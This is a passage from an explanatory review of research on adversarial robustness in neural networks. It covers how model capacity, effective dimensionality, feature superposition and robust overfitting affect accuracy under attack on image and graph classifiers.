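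Adversarial training also changed effective dimensionality. When Khachaturov and Mullins perturbed the weights as well as the images during training, effective dimensionality fell by an average of 24% for a ResNet18, and by 29% with extra training data. Across networks trained in different ways, accuracy under attack relative to clean accuracy rose by about 5.5 percentage points for each reduction of 10 in effective dimensionality. They removed outliers before fitting this trend and do not claim it is causal. Confidence may be a confounder, since large scores can both flatten the loss and make gradient attacks fail. But the general trend also held under AutoAttack, so failed attacks are unlikely to explain all of it.

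Higher capacity also mostly helped in more recent experiments on small models. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) compares networks of sizes 24, 48 and 64 that tell 4s from 9s. With a random 7×7 patch of each image blacked out, their F1 scores (an accuracy measure that balances false alarms and misses) were 0.847, 0.860 and 0.862. The largest network also did better than the smallest under Gaussian noise, but the experiment did not use adversarial perturbations.

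*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) separates the effect of a layer's width from that of the number of classes per dimension. Its small networks pass information about several classes through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, so the directions that represent the classes must overlap. An attack on one class can exploit its overlap with another. Accuracy under attack fell when classes were added at a fixed width, and rose when the width increased from 2 to 5 with the ratio of classes to dimensions unchanged.

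*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) measures how many extra examples a model needs to keep its error at a fixed level under attack. The models learn a synthetic task from examples in their input, without changing their weights. For attack budgets up to 1.5, the number of extra examples grew roughly as the square of the budget. The coefficient of this growth fell with each increase in capacity from 16 to 256, so larger models needed fewer extra examples for the same budget.

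### Robust overfitting

The width experiments rarely separate capacity from overfitting, but comparing a network at different stages of adversarial training can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that error on attacked test images eventually rises during adversarial training, while the network continues to fit the attacked training images better. This robust overfitting occurred on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. The architecture and data stay the same throughout a training run, so the number of parameters can't explain why the network becomes more vulnerable later in training.

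Rice and colleagues found that early stopping matched the gains of nearly all the recent improvements to adversarial training they examined. No other remedy on its own, including regularization and data augmentation, did significantly better. They also found double descent in adversarially trained networks, but it did not explain robust overfitting. A larger network can therefore do better than a smaller one and still become less robust if training continues too long.

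Label noise can partly explain robust overfitting. Sanyal and colleagues point out that early stopping can reduce vulnerability by preventing the network from memorising wrong labels. But Donhauser and colleagues produced robust overfitting in logistic regression with correct labels, so it can occur without label noise.

Robust overfitting doesn't require a steep score either. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes networks whose architecture limits their Lipschitz constant to 1. One of these networks, trained for 3,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, classified almost every training image correctly, with a proof that no ℓ2 perturbation of size 1 could change the label. Accuracy on test images was much worse at every perturbation size. A small Lipschitz constant doesn't ensure that the scores on new images are correct or far from zero.

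These networks had enough capacity to fit the available images robustly, so *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* concludes that capacity was not the bottleneck. It predicts that larger models would help with far more training data. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports results consistent with this for graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network from their links and attributes. With a fixed amount of training data, accuracy under attack first rose and then fell as capacity increased. At a given capacity, more training data improved accuracy, and larger models tended to be more robust when they had enough data.
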